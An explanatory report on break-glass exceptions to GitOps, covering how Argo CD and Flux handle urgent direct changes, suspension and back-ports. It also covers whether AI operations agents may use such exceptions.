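# Break-glass exceptions to GitOps for AI agents that respond to production incidents

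## How GitOps works and what a break-glass exception is

GitOps is a way of running software in which a Git repository holds files that describe how a system should be set up, and a program continuously applies them to the running system. Git is the version-control tool that most programmers use for source code. It records every change to a file along with the author, the date and the text before and after. To change the production system (the one customers use), an engineer edits the files and the program applies the change. The configuration in the repository is called the *desired state*. The program, called the *GitOps controller*, compares the desired state with the running system and applies the difference. Argo CD and Flux are two such controllers.

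*OpenGitOps 1.0 is finally here and why you should care* (Garfield and Rigby, 2021) credits Alexis Richardson with coining the term "GitOps". An early article, *Oh Hai GitOps. What is GitOps?* (Governor, 2017), describes it as operations by pull request, based on the practice at the software company Weaveworks.

In an outage, there may not be time to go through the repository, or the systems behind it may not work. Teams therefore keep an emergency way to bypass it, called a break-glass exception. These exceptions were written for human engineers. Teams now also have *operations agents*, which are AI systems built on a language model that investigate incidents and propose or make changes. They must decide whether an agent may use the exception too.

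### One ordinary change

Argo CD and Flux work on Kubernetes, which Kubernetes' *Concepts* defines as an open source platform for managing containerized workloads. A container packages an application with the other software it needs to run. A group of machines that Kubernetes manages is called a cluster. Requests to inspect or change a cluster go to the Kubernetes API, a server that validates each request and stores the result. To send requests by hand, people usually use kubectl, a command-line program.

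Suppose a payments service keeps crashing because it needs more memory than its limit of 512 MiB, and an engineer wants to raise the limit to 1 GiB. The limit is one line in a manifest, the file that describes the service to Kubernetes. She creates a branch, which is a separate version of the repository's files, edits the number and opens a pull request, a proposal that shows her colleagues the old line beside the new one. This starts automated checks, such as whether the file is well formed and whether the new limit is within company rules. A colleague reads the change and approves it. She then merges her branch into the main branch.

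At this point the desired state sets a limit of 1 GiB, but the running service still has 512 MiB. The controller pulls the main branch, compares it with the cluster and sends the update to the Kubernetes API. Kubernetes then starts the service's containers with the higher limit. The controller keeps comparing and correcting, a process called *reconciliation*, even when no one has merged a change.

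AWS's *Argo CD* guide describes the same sequence, in which a reviewed pull request is merged, Argo CD pulls the new files, and it compares them with the live state before deploying. Changes to a program's code take longer. *Accelerating Control Systems with GitOps* (Gonzalez and Acosta, 2025) lists nine steps for the software that runs the accelerators at Fermilab, the American particle-physics laboratory. After the merge, a pipeline builds a container image and publishes it to a registry. The GitOps tooling then detects the new version, and the repository must be updated to match before the change reaches the cluster. Changing a memory limit doesn't require a new image, so the example above is close to the shortest form of the normal process.

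### The four principles

OpenGitOps, a standards project whose founding members include Amazon, GitHub and Red Hat, reduces all this to four principles. In plain words:

1. **Declarative.** The files state the result (this service may use 1 GiB), and leave out the commands that would produce it.
2. **Versioned and immutable.** The store keeps every version of the desired state, and nobody can quietly rewrite an old one.
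3. **Pulled automatically.** The controller fetches the files itself, without waiting for somebody to push them.
4. **Continuously reconciled.** The controller keeps observing the running system and keeps trying to bring it to the desired state.

In the official wording of the last two principles, "software agents" means ordinary programs such as Argo CD, not AI agents. Garfield and Rigby read the second and third principles somewhat more strictly. A file that specifies the "latest" version of a program does not count as versioned, because its meaning changes while its text stays the same, which leaves no definite version to roll back to. A controller that acts only when a merge triggers it does not fully meet the third principle, because it should have access to the desired state at all times.

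The fourth principle causes trouble in an emergency because the controller may reverse an urgent repair. Garfield and Rigby distinguish a change to the desired state, which is normal operation, from a change to the running system, which is *drift*. In both cases, the controller should try to apply what the repository holds. Argo CD marks an application "OutOfSync" whenever its live state differs from the target in Git. This comparison cannot distinguish an engineer's repair from an accident or an intrusion. Governor describes a gentler approach at Weaveworks in 2017, where tools detected a divergence and alerted the team's chat, and other tools could then bring the live and desired states back into agreement. Whether a controller today reverses a repair, and how soon, depends on its settings.

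The four principles don't include code review, pull requests or tests. Review is part of GitOps in practice (it is in Governor's list for Weaveworks and in the Fermilab pipeline), but a team could skip it for an hour and still satisfy every principle.

### What the route provides, and why it suits an AI agent

The ordinary route gives a team a review before each change takes effect, a record of who changed what, and a commit to revert if the change turns out badly. Red Hat, which sells a Kubernetes platform, argues for GitOps using the example of a shared cluster that its staff managed by hand until one engineer admitted that a single slip had nearly wiped out the whole environment. After the team moved a new cluster to GitOps, one revert command could restore the last good configuration. Red Hat also claims that incidents fall dramatically when organisations adopt GitOps, but gives no figures.

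Reverting a commit may not be enough to recover from an outage. Garfield and Rigby note that the desired state generally leaves out persistent data, such as the contents of a database. Reverting therefore restores the 512 MiB limit but not rows that a faulty release deleted in the meantime.

The pull model also keeps production credentials inside the cluster, where the controller runs. Cloudingenium, a tutorial site, contrasts this with the older "push" model, in which an outside build system logs in to the cluster to deliver each change and so has to store a key to production. The engineer in the example never needed a production credential.

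The main appeal of GitOps for an operations agent is that proposing a change takes different permissions from making it. A team can let an agent create branches and open pull requests without giving it access to the cluster. If the agent misreads the logs and asks for the wrong limit on the wrong service, a reviewer can catch the mistake in the pull request before it affects the payments service. The record also shows who initiated each change, whether they held the right privileges, and whether somebody reviewed and approved those privileges before the change went live. Red Hat says regulated firms must be able to show all of this for every change, including those made by AI agents as they take on such work.

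Octopus Deploy, a vendor of deployment software, points out that where a controller applies whatever the repository contains, write access to the production files is a form of production access. An agent that may approve and merge its own pull requests can change production without holding any cluster credential. Giving an agent repository access but no cluster access is therefore an effective safeguard only if somebody else controls the merge.

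### The exception and its two forms

Automated changes are usually fast and secure, but they cannot cover every case, "especially during an incident", according to the summary of Beekley's (2022) talk, *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*. (SREs are site reliability engineers, who keep services running.) An engineer with production access can handle the remaining cases, but that access creates a risk that the engineer will make a mistake or that somebody will take over the account.

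A *break-glass exception* is a pre-agreed, recorded and temporary departure from the normal change route in an emergency. All three properties are required. An administrator who uses permanent rights to run a command in an emergency also departs from that route, but this is not a break-glass exception, because the access is not temporary, there was no prior agreement on when it is allowed, and there may be no record that anybody will read.

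The departure can take two forms, which discussions of break-glass access do not always separate. In an *emergency merge*, the change still goes through Git but skips some of the review or testing. Our engineer merges the new limit on her own authority, and a colleague reads it the next morning. All four GitOps principles still hold. The history is complete, the change can be reverted, and the controller applies it as usual, but the team gives up the check beforehand. An emergency merge also needs a working Git server and controller, so it can't help when either has failed.

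In a *direct change*, someone changes the running system through its API without a commit. Changing the memory limit this way takes a single kubectl command, which the API server treats the same whether it comes from an engineer's laptop or from a program inside the cluster. Kubernetes' *The kubectl command-line tool* recommends managing production workloads from version-controlled files, because one-off commands are harder to reproduce and audit. A direct change still works when Git is down, but it requires a production credential and creates drift, meaning the repository no longer matches the running system. Octopus Deploy's account of break-glass exceptions covers only this form, and most of the hard questions about AI agents concern it too.

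### Where the term comes from

The name "break-glass" refers to fire alarms behind a pane that the user must break, according to *Design for Least Privilege*, a guide by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues drawn from practice at Google. Hospital computer systems used the idea by the early 2000s. *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from the NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee, which represents three trade bodies for medical equipment, describes emergency access for operators when the normal login fails. American regulators treated emergency access as part of security rather than an exemption from it. The health department's rule on electronic patient data calls it "a necessary part of access controls", and ONC's *Test Procedure for §170.314(d)(6) Emergency access* (2012) repeats the passage.

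*How to break access control in a controlled manner*, by Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, describes a break-glass policy that a hospital in Porto designed for users who could log in but lacked permission to see a record. More than 500 doctors used the hospital's records system daily, and most of them could not open the most sensitive results, such as HIV tests. Under the policy, a user who was denied access saw a warning that they could still proceed but that the system would record every action. The screen froze until the user declined or chose a reason. The system then notified the responsible superior. The designers wanted to combine maximum freedom with maximum responsibility, and they considered the scheme better than the existing custom of walking into the paper records room to look. They had not yet fully tested it, and they worried that managers would receive too many notifications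 to bother reading them.

In an outage, as in the two hospital cases, the normal route may be broken, or it may work but be too slow to limit the harm. The Porto safeguard is harder to apply to AI agents because it relies on a person who reads the warning, knows that a superior will ask questions, and reconsiders. An operations agent has no job to lose, so the deterrent has to apply to whoever gave it the permission.

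In operations, the meaning of "break-glass" has broadened. For Barrett and colleagues, a breakglass mechanism bypasses the authorization system completely. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024) describes emergency access that mostly stays within the authorization system. For the most critical services, a second person must approve even an emergency request, with one exception for getting out of a lockout. Under GitOps, breaking glass means bypassing the usual route for changes, so an engineer can break glass by making a change directly through the Kubernetes API even if she has permission to use it.

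### What an exception has to settle

Before the payments service crashes, the team needs answers to four questions.

The on-call engineer might open the exception, or an operations agent might, either with a person's approval or alone. Barrett and colleagues would let only the reliability team open it, and they warn that an approval step has little value where people don't feel able to refuse.

*Standing access* is permission that somebody holds all the time. An agent with it can make a direct change whenever it decides to, even when there is no emergency. A *time-bounded credential* expires by itself. At Google, such a grant typically lasts less than a day.

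If the controller keeps running during the repair, it may reset the limit to 512 MiB while the engineer is still watching the service recover. Pausing the controller (*suspension*) protects the repair but can also delay other people's merged changes to the same resources.

To make the repository and the cluster match again, someone has to either write the new limit into the manifest or decide to remove it from the cluster. This step is called the *back-port*. If nobody does it, the service runs on a setting that isn't recorded in the repository and that nobody has reviewed. When the controller resumes, it restores the old limit and the crash returns.

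An emergency merge answers the last two by itself, which is a good reason to prefer it whenever the route is working.

The evidence on how teams answer these questions is uneven. Controller settings are public, so anyone can work out how long the software part of the route takes, but not how long a reviewer takes to respond. Written procedures show what organisations require, and proposed designs show what engineers believe they could build. For agents already in use, the main accounts come from the companies that sell or run them. Incident reports provide the closest view of how people and systems behave under pressure, but they cover only the outages that somebody chose to publish. Experiments can test a single step, such as the back-port, but under more controlled conditions than a real outage. Only surveys and logs show how often anything happens, and surveys rely on people being willing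 to report it.

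## How long a Git change takes, and what the controller does to a direct one

The time a Git change takes divides into five stages: drafting, automated checks, review and merge, detection of the new commit, and rollout. The controllers' documentation covers detection and part of the rollout. The time for the other stages depends on the team. Its checks may take thirty seconds or half an hour, and at three in the morning the wait for a reviewer may be longer than all the other stages combined. An operations agent can draft the payments service's new memory limit in seconds, but this saves little time because a one-line change is quick to draft anyway.

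### Detection and rollout

Argo CD finds new commits by polling the Git server. *Automated Sync Policy* gives the default interval as 120 seconds plus a random delay of up to 60 seconds, so a merged commit waits at most three minutes to be detected. If merges come at random moments and the extra delay is evenly spread, the average wait is about 76 seconds. According to *High Availability*, comparing an application with the repository then takes milliseconds and applying the difference (a *sync*) takes seconds, although each copy of the controller has only ten workers for syncing by default. Kubernetes must still start new containers and wait for them to become healthy, and changing the polling interval doesn't shorten that step.

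A webhook removes most of the detection delay. The Git server sends Argo CD a message when somebody pushes a commit, and Argo CD checks the repository at once. Argo CD's *Webhook Configuration* explains that the message can only trigger the same refresh as polling, so a forged message cannot deploy anything by itself. Polling continues, so a lost message delays detection by about three minutes. Teams have to set up the webhook themselves. In *Setup ArgoCD webhook*, GitLab's infrastructure team lists one as work still to do, so that merged changes can sync immediately.

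Flux looks for new commits at an interval set in an object called a GitRepository. Another object, called a Kustomization, sets which directory Flux applies and how often it checks the cluster for drift. Flux's documentation page *Kustomization* suggests one minute for commits and 60 minutes for drift in production, and gives a minimum of 60 seconds for the drift interval. Flux applies a new commit as soon as it has fetched it, without waiting for the next drift check. Detecting a commit takes up to a minute with the suggested values, and up to five minutes with those in the page's introductory example.

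An engineer can skip the wait by running `argocd app sync` or `flux reconcile`. k8s-sre-ref, an unsigned command reference for reliability engineers, lists both under emergency controls. Both commands require access to the controller or the cluster. An agent that can only open pull requests has neither, so a webhook helps it more than it helps the engineer.

Retry settings can delay an urgent commit for much longer than polling does. Argo CD does not retry a failed sync of the same commit unless the team has configured retries. The sample settings in its documentation allow five retries, with waits that start at 5 seconds and double each time, for a total of 155 seconds. Flux does retry, but it uses the drift-check interval unless the team sets a separate retry interval. If drift checks run every 60 minutes, a team that hasn't done so could wait an hour after a failed attempt, which is presumably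 why Flux's production example sets the retry interval to two minutes.

A sync window, which restricts deployments to certain hours, can keep the commit from being deployed. In mkdev's tutorial *Argo CD Self-Heal, Sync Windows and Diffing*, the window allows deployments only between 9 pm and 3 am on weekdays. After a pull request is merged, Argo CD marks the application as out of sync but deploys nothing until the window is changed. A team with such a window needs to decide beforehand who may open it during an outage.

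Argo CD has a rollback command that returns an application to an earlier deployment, but it does not work while automated sync is on. To undo a bad change, the engineer must either turn automated sync off first or revert the commit, and the revert then goes through the same five stages. For Flux, k8s-sre-ref lists only the Git revert. Deleting a faulty component's file from Git may not remove the component, because Argo CD's automated sync leaves it running unless the team has enabled pruning.

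### What happens to a direct change

Suppose the on-call engineer bypasses Git and raises the payments service's limit to 1 GiB with kubectl. The rollout starts immediately. How long the new limit lasts in Argo CD depends mainly on self-heal, a setting that makes the controller reverse direct changes.

With self-heal on, Argo CD restores the 512 MiB limit within seconds. In the version 3 source code, the fixed delay defaults to zero, and the controller waits between repeated attempts, starting at 2 seconds and tripling each time up to 300 seconds. The sample settings that ship with Argo CD 3.2.1 also describe increasing waits, so the default delay of 5 seconds given in the documentation is probably out of date.

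The discrepancy hardly matters to an engineer who makes one change, because the controller reverts it almost at once either way. It matters more for an operations agent that reapplies its fix whenever the old limit comes back. The wait before each reversal would grow from 2 seconds to 6, 18, 54 and 162, and then to five minutes, and the agent could mistake the longer waits for recovery. Every reversal also starts another rollout, which adds restarts to a service that was already crashing.

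Self-heal is off by default in Argo CD, even when automated sync is on. In a demonstration, mkdev uses kubectl to lower a service from three copies to two. With automated sync alone, Argo CD almost instantly reports the application as out of sync but leaves the change in place. It restores the third copy only after mkdev enables self-heal.

Without self-heal, the engineer's 1 GiB limit stays in place until Argo CD applies a later commit. Argo CD attempts an automated sync only once for each combination of commit and application settings, so a new commit leads to another sync, which restores the old 512 MiB limit. A colleague's edit to an unrelated part of the same repository could be enough, unless the team has told Argo CD which paths matter to each application. The crash may then return hours after the incident, when nobody is watching and nothing about the payments service appears to have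 changed.

An application that combines files from several sources is even less predictable. According to Argo CD's documentation, a change in one source can trigger a sync even if the source that contains the memory limit has not changed. The documentation advises teams with such applications to turn off automated sync if they need a live change to last.

Flux normally corrects drift the next time it reconciles. With drift checks every 60 minutes, the new limit can last up to an hour. A new commit makes Flux reconcile at once, so the limit is reverted sooner.

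The warning in k8s-sre-ref that incident patches "will be reverted within minutes" is therefore only a rough guide. k8s-sre-ref recommends either pausing the controller first or committing the fix immediately after patching. The second option works only if the commit gets through the whole Git route before the controller reverts the patch. That is plausible when the next drift check is 50 minutes away, but not when self-heal acts within seconds.

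### Suspending reconciliation

The engineer can protect the repair for longer by suspending reconciliation. In Flux, `flux suspend kustomization` stops drift correction for everything in the chosen Kustomization. In Argo CD, she can turn off automated sync for the application, which also stops self-heal. k8s-sre-ref lists disabling self-heal as another way to pause Argo CD, but that leaves automated sync running, so the next commit can still remove the repair.

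If a colleague merges a security patch for the payments service during the pause, the pull request shows as merged but the cluster keeps running the vulnerable version. An agent that suspends a Kustomization covering thirty services to protect one memory limit delays merged changes to all thirty.

Both controllers use an on/off setting that doesn't expire. Octopus Deploy recommends logging each suspension, limiting how long it lasts and having a procedure for reconciling safely afterwards. The team has to add the time limit itself, for example with a scheduled job that resumes the controller or an alert that goes off after an hour. Giving the agent a credential that expires doesn't end the suspension, so the controller could stay suspended long after the agent loses access.

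Flux allows narrower exceptions. An engineer can add an annotation (a small piece of metadata) to a single resource in the cluster, and Flux then stops updating or deleting that resource but continues with the others. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) announced a way to exempt a single field. A rule covering the payments service's memory settings would preserve the engineer's 1 GiB limit while Flux corrected the rest of the service. If no other controller has claimed the field, Flux copies the live value into the configuration it applies, so a kubectl edit stays.

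Flux's ignore rules are meant for fields that another controller manages permanently, such as the number of copies that an autoscaler sets, rather than for emergency changes. Flux leaves an ignored field out of its drift comparison, so nobody looking at Flux would see that the limit is 1 GiB in the cluster and 512 MiB in the repository. Later edits to the limit in Git would also have no effect on the running service until someone removed the rule, so a rule left behind after an incident could keep the back-port from taking effect.

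### Why a parent application can undo a suspension

Argo CD and Flux keep their own settings as objects in the cluster, and many teams manage those objects through Git too. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Managing Kubernetes workloads using the app of apps pattern in ArgoCD* (2025) describes one common arrangement, in which a single parent application deploys and manages many child applications, each of which deploys a service.

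The child's automated-sync setting is then part of the parent's desired state. If the engineer turns it off by hand, she creates drift in the parent. If the parent has self-heal on, it turns the setting back on, and the child can then undo her change to the service as well by restoring the 512 MiB limit.

Argo CD can also generate applications from a template called an ApplicationSet. Argo CD's *Controlling if/when the ApplicationSet controller modifies Application resources* describes a separate controller that compares each application with the template and patches any difference. By default, this controller reverses any attempt to turn off automated sync on one of these applications.

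The team can prevent this by configuring the parent or template to ignore the child's automated-sync setting. Argo CD's *Cluster Bootstrapping* gives the rule for a parent application, and the ApplicationSet documentation gives the equivalent for a template. The team has to add the rule before an incident, because it belongs in the parent's configuration, and Argo CD recommends that only administrators be able to change the parent's repository. A missing rule would be slow to diagnose during an outage, because the ApplicationSet controller logs its patches only at the debug level, and an engineer may find nothing in the ordinary logs about why her suspension disappeared.

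Sylva, an open-source cloud platform for telecom operators, had the same problem with Flux. Flux installs each packaged application through an object called a HelmRelease, and Sylva's *HelmReleases un-suspended during workload-cluster delete hooks* describes a job that suspended several of these before deleting a cluster. By the end of the job none was still suspended, and the removal of a storage component had failed. The periodic reconciliation of the parent Kustomizations had removed the suspend setting. Sylva's developers reproduced this by suspending a HelmRelease and reconciling its parent, which removed the setting.

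The command's field manager may explain the result. Kubernetes records this name to identify which program set each field of an object. According to Flux's documentation, Flux reverses kubectl edits to the objects it manages, but preserves added fields if the command sets the field manager to `flux-client-side-apply`. Flux's kubectl example for suspending a Kustomization includes that option, but the command in Sylva's report does not. Flux also advises leaving the suspend field out of Git, because a file that sets it to false will overwrite a manual suspension. A team that plans to let an agent suspend reconciliation should test the exact command with the parent running, since a successful API response does not mean that the suspension will last.

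### Changes that never show as drift

The engineer's new memory limit shows up as drift because a manifest in Git sets the old one. During an outage, people and agents also create resources that aren't in any manifest, such as a temporary copy of a service or an extra permission. Argo CD compares the cluster with the files that belong to each application. An undeclared resource belongs to no application, so Argo CD can show an application as "Synced" while the resource keeps running.

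Argo CD calls such a resource *orphaned*. According to Argo CD's *Orphaned Resources Monitoring*, an administrator can turn on warnings about orphaned resources for a project, but this may slow Argo CD down if the project covers a crowded part of the cluster. The feature covers only resources in a namespace, a named subdivision of the cluster, so it would miss a cluster-wide permission that somebody granted to an agent during the incident. A security team would probably want to find that kind of leftover most.

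Argo CD does not report a copy of an existing resource as drift either. It can track a resource with an annotation containing that resource's name and location. Argo CD's *Resource Tracking* explains that if somebody copies a resource and the annotation still names the original, the copy does not affect the application's sync status and Argo CD does not mark it for deletion. The copy does appear in the user interface, where an engineer could notice it.

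Flux deletes an object when it applied that object earlier and the file has since been removed from Git, so it should leave objects it never applied in place. Neither controller will reliably remove the objects an agent creates directly. Whoever back-ports the agent's changes to Git needs a separate list of those objects, for example from the API server's request log.

### When direct access is worth the risk

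The timings so far suggest a way to compare the two routes. The minutes in this table are illustrative, not measurements from an incident.

| Stage | Slow Git route | Fast Git route | Direct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Automated checks | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Review and merge | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Detection | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rollout | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total (minutes)** | **20** | **6** | **2.2** |

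On the slow route, a change goes through the ordinary checks, waits for a reviewer to be woken, and then waits for Argo CD's longest polling delay. On the fast route, the change is still reviewed, but by someone already on the incident call. It goes through a shorter set of checks meant for urgent changes, and a webhook lets Argo CD detect it almost immediately.

Direct access pays for itself when

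c(T_git − T_direct) > Δp·H + q·R

The left side is the value of a faster repair, where c is the cost of the outage per minute and T_git and T_direct are the times the two routes take. The right side is the expected cost of bypassing Git. Δp is the added chance of a harmful change when nobody reviews it beforehand, and H is the cost of such a change. q is the chance that the team forgets the back-port, and R is the cost of forgetting it, for instance if the crash returns.

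Suppose the outage costs $1,000 a minute, direct access adds a 2% chance of a harmful change that costs $500,000, and there is a 10% chance of a missed back-port that costs $30,000. The right side is then $10,000 + $3,000 = $13,000. A direct change saves 17.8 minutes compared with the slow Git route, which is worth $17,800, so it passes. It saves only 3.8 minutes compared with the fast route, which is worth $3,800, so it fails.

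The case for giving an agent production access depends heavily on how slow the team's Git route is. Moving from the slow route to the fast one saves 14 of the 17.8 minutes without giving up the review or handing out a production credential. For a team in this position, a webhook and an on-call reviewer are better choices than an exception for the agent. If the outage cost more than about $3,400 a minute, though, direct access would be worthwhile even compared with the fast route.

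The result is also sensitive to the added risk, Δp, which few teams could estimate to within a percentage point. With the other figures unchanged, a direct change beats the slow route only if Δp is below about 3%, and the fast route only if it is below 0.16%. Delays in getting access can also change the result. If the agent waits five minutes for someone to approve a temporary credential, the direct route takes 7.2 minutes and saves $12,800 compared with the slow route, just short of the $13,000 needed to break even.

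The formula assumes that the fix works. If the agent's diagnosis has only a 60% chance of being right, the expected saving over the slow Git route falls to $10,680 and direct access no longer passes. But direct access is worth more in the many outages that take several attempts. A team that learns within two minutes that a fix has failed can try another, while the slow route takes 20 minutes per attempt. Each attempt does, however, bring its own chance of harm.

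The harm from suspension, including any delay to security patches, is also missing, as is the risk from standing access between incidents. A team deciding whether to create the exception should consider both over a year, including days without incidents.

Another problem is that the formula uses averages, so it treats a 2% chance of losing $500,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $10,000. That is reasonable for a large company but may not be for one that the larger loss would bankrupt. An agent's mistakes may also come in groups. If it misreads a particular alert, it may misread it on every service that raises it, so a 2% risk per change can mean a small chance of damaging many services in one night.

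### When the Git route itself is down

If part of the Git route has failed, T_git also includes the time needed to repair it, which changes the comparison. The team's remaining options depend on which part failed.

If the automated checks are the only thing down, an emergency merge is enough. Somebody needs permission to merge without the checks, but nobody needs a production credential, and a colleague can still read the change first.

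If the controller is down, it can't apply new commits or reverse direct changes. The team can still review and merge the new memory limit as usual, then apply the merged file to the cluster by hand. This requires production access, but it leaves no drift, so the controller has nothing to reverse when it comes back.

A failed Git server is harder to work around because nobody can merge changes. It helps to have a mirror, a copy of the repository on a second server, and GitLab's written procedures use one for this purpose. Without a mirror, the team has to make a direct change, and the controller may still interfere with it.

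Flux keeps the content it last fetched from Git inside the cluster and applies it from there. It can therefore keep correcting drift from that content while the Git server is unreachable and the engineers cannot change the desired state. Before making the repair, they would have to suspend reconciliation by command, since they cannot commit the suspension. A parent Kustomization working from its own stored copy could then remove the suspension.

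Argo CD probably behaves differently. It does not attempt an automated sync for an application in an error state, and its source code sets a default grace period of 180 seconds for repeated errors fetching the repository. It therefore seems that self-heal would stop after about three minutes without Git, and a direct change would survive until the Git server came back. This is an inference from the settings, and stored data could alter the result. A team can check by cutting a test cluster off from Git and making a direct change.

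The Git route may also have broken long before the outage. k8s-sre-ref warns that the controller's credentials for the repository can expire without anyone noticing. The team would then find out only when an urgent commit failed to deploy.

Even a working controller can cause an incident. Flux's 2026 announcement describes one on a small cluster where an autoscaler was allowed to run far fewer copies of a service than the manifest in Git specified. At each reconciliation, Flux raised the number to match Git. The extra copies did not fit on the existing machines, so the cluster added a machine. The autoscaler then reduced the number of copies, and the cluster removed the new machine because it was idle. The cycle restarted at the next reconciliation. The team classed this as a SEV2, which at many companies is the second-highest level of severity. A faster way to change the cluster directly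 would not have fixed the cause, because Git was not the bottleneck. If an operations agent had also set the number of copies, three programs would have been overwriting the same field.

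## What written procedures require before, during and after an exception

A team that wants to allow direct changes in emergencies has to write down when they are allowed, who may make them and how they get back into Git. Runbooks, vendor guidance and formal standards contain such requirements. These documents don't show whether anyone meets the requirements, and a team may not read its runbook until an emergency.

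Comptech Lab's published break-glass rules for one small platform are unusually detailed. *ADR 0025 — GitOps-only operations and break-glass policy* (2026) sets the policy, and *Break-glass procedure for fleet operations* gives the steps for the engineer on call. (An ADR, or architecture decision record, is a dated note explaining one design choice.) The platform has two clusters running OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, with Argo CD as the controller. According to Comptech Lab's *On-call and escalation*, one person currently operates the platform, and it has no customer-facing service guarantee. Its rules can't be taken as common practice, but they are specific enough to apply to the payments service and then to an agent.

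### Deciding that Git is too slow

Under ADR 0025, an operator may change the cluster directly only if four conditions hold at the moment of acting:

1. There is a declared production incident, or production impact is imminent.
2. Argo CD cannot restore the cluster by itself in time.
3. Something has to be corrected in under fifteen minutes.
4. No change through Git can finish within those fifteen minutes.

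If any condition fails or the operator is unsure, she opens a merge request (MR), GitLab's name for a pull request. The policy rules out "faster than an MR" as a reason for an exception.

In the payments example, Argo CD is healthy but can't end the crash, because Git still holds the old limit. The engineer may raise the limit directly if her team has only the slow, 20-minute Git route, but not if it has the six-minute one. This matches the earlier cost comparison. A strict reader might still refuse the direct change in both cases, because the policy's typical reasons for the second condition are all faults in the GitOps machinery, such as a degraded Argo CD or a webhook that blocks reconciliation.

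Neither document defines when the fifteen minutes begin. The on-call page allows 90 minutes to respond to an incident, so the operator may first see the alert long after a merge request could have been merged.

### Before and during the change

Before changing anything, the operator opens an issue that names the cluster, the resource and the reason the change can't go through Git. She pages the on-call platform lead, then looks up which Argo CD application owns the resource to find the repository and directory where the back-port must go. She saves a full copy of every resource she intends to change and checks the four conditions again. If Argo CD has recovered in the meantime, she stops.

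The person who wants to make a direct change has to page the lead but doesn't have to wait for an answer, unless the action is on a short list of forbidden ones. For most direct changes, then, that person alone judges whether the change is allowed.

The change should be as small as possible. Comptech Lab prefers patching one field to editing a whole resource, and editing a resource to deleting and recreating it. Before running a command, the operator logs the exact command, her account name and the time. If she logs in to a machine, she records the whole session. Afterwards she saves the new state and confirms that the symptom has gone.

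The printed commands for these steps mistakenly write the saved copy and the command log to a path with a wildcard in it, which Bash expands only to paths that already exist. The first time somebody follows the page in a fresh directory, neither file exists, so both writes fail, but the next line still makes the change. An operator would probably see the errors and correct the path, though under pressure she might not. A script that ignored errors would leave a direct change with no log and no copy to restore.

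The procedure also has no step for suspending reconciliation, which doesn't matter when Argo CD is down. If Argo CD is running, self-heal could undo the repair, so a team copying the procedure for cases like the payments service would need to add steps to suspend reconciliation and resume it afterward.

### The 24-hour back-port

Within 24 hours of the logged time of the change, the operator must either revert it using the copy she saved or get a merge request with the same change approved by the people responsible for that part of the repository, merge it and confirm that Argo CD reports the application as synced and healthy. By the same deadline, she must also commit an audit record to the repository covering the four conditions, the commands, the state before and after, and a link to the merge request or proof of the revert. Comptech Lab treats a change without a record after 24 hours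 as unauthorised.

The policy rejects a complete ban on direct changes because Argo CD can itself be the broken part, and a ban would then turn recoverable incidents into long outages. It rejects a deadline of seven or thirty days because such a deadline "empirically becomes 'never'", although it gives no figures for this. Its 24-hour deadline also fits the usual handover between on-call shifts. An operator may make a direct change before writing its audit record only when repairing Argo CD itself, and must still write the record within a day.

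The audit template has a field for the person who made the change but none for the person who must back-port it. On a platform with one operator, these are the same person. In a larger team, the shift of the person who made the change may end before the merge request is ready, and a named owner would prevent the next engineer from assuming that somebody else is handling it.

The 24-hour limit applies to the change, not to the access. The on-call page advises operators to keep login files for both clusters loaded in their shells, which gives them standing access. The procedure does not revert the change automatically when the time runs out, so a person has to notice the deadline and act.

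Some direct changes have no corresponding manifest in Git. In Comptech Lab's example, a machine has kernel errors, so the operator *cordons* it, which stops Kubernetes from placing new work there, and moves the existing work elsewhere. The follow-up is either to repair the machine and return it to service or to open a merge request that removes it for good. In a second version of the example, the operator clicks "Cordon" in the web console and writes nothing down. Everybody forgets over the weekend, and the machine stays out of use. Cordoning was the right decision both times, but the second operator broke the policy because nobody could later find out who did what.

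Someone reviews the audit records every quarter. If the same kind of emergency change keeps appearing, the team is supposed to add a permanent fix to Git.

### Changes that need a merge request even in an emergency

Under ADR 0025, an operator using break-glass may not disable the security software or its admission policies, grant administrator rights, edit the cluster's central database or signing keys, or silently replace credentials that other systems use. These changes need a merge request with the usual review, even during an outage.

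The policy allows a forbidden action when that action is itself the repair, for example when a misconfigured security policy is causing the outage. The operator must then name a second reviewer in the audit record. It's unclear who this would be, since the on-call page lists no backup for either cluster and Comptech Lab's *Overview* describes the roles that review its policies as "sometimes the same person".

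The ban on granting rights affects agents in a way the policy doesn't mention. Suppose an operations agent can only read the cluster, and during an outage the engineer wants to let it change the payments service. The ban would forbid giving the agent's account a broad new role, so the team would have to define its emergency permissions in Git and review them beforehand, then only activate them during the incident.

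### GitLab's way of staying inside Git

GitLab's *Deploying chef-repo changes via ops.gitlab.net during a high-severity incident* describes a second way to deploy Chef changes when the usual route is broken. Chef is a tool that configures servers from files in a repository. This is not strictly GitOps, because a pipeline pushes the changes out, but the emergency is similar.

Normally engineers merge Chef changes on GitLab's main server, which copies them to a mirror repository on a separate server. The mirror's pipeline then applies them. If the main server's checks are down during a severity 1 or 2 incident and the fix requires a Chef change, the engineer works directly on the mirror. She creates a branch with her fix, then switches off copying from the main server, because the next copy would silently overwrite her change. She then enables merge requests on the mirror, where they are normally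 off, and opens one. She may merge it herself if she immediately notes this in the incident timeline. The pipeline applies the change to a staging system first and to production only if staging succeeds.

This is an emergency merge, which preserves much more of the normal process than a direct change does. The fix still has a commit, a visible diff and a test on staging, and nobody logs in to a production server to type it, but no second person reviews it. The engineer also needs significant access, namely owner rights on the mirror. If she lacks them, she uses a shared administrator account from the team's password store.

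GitLab asks for the back-port "ASAP after incident" but sets no deadline. The engineer opens a merge request with the same change on the main server and turns copying to the mirror back on after it merges. Until then, other people's merged Chef changes can't reach the mirror by the normal path, so colleagues have a reason to press for the back-port. Under ADR 0025, that pressure has to come from a deadline. If somebody turns copying back on before the merge, the emergency fix is lost.

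### Vendor guidance

General guidance is much less detailed. AWS's *Implement break-glass procedures* recommends special roles and users for emergencies such as a failed login system, a security incident or the absence of key staff. These should require a hardware device at login, trigger alerts when used, and be part of the incident response process. AWS gives no duration and does not mention writing changes back to a repository. It also intends these roles to "bypass established controls" and "update guardrails", much of which ADR 0025 forbids even in an emergency.

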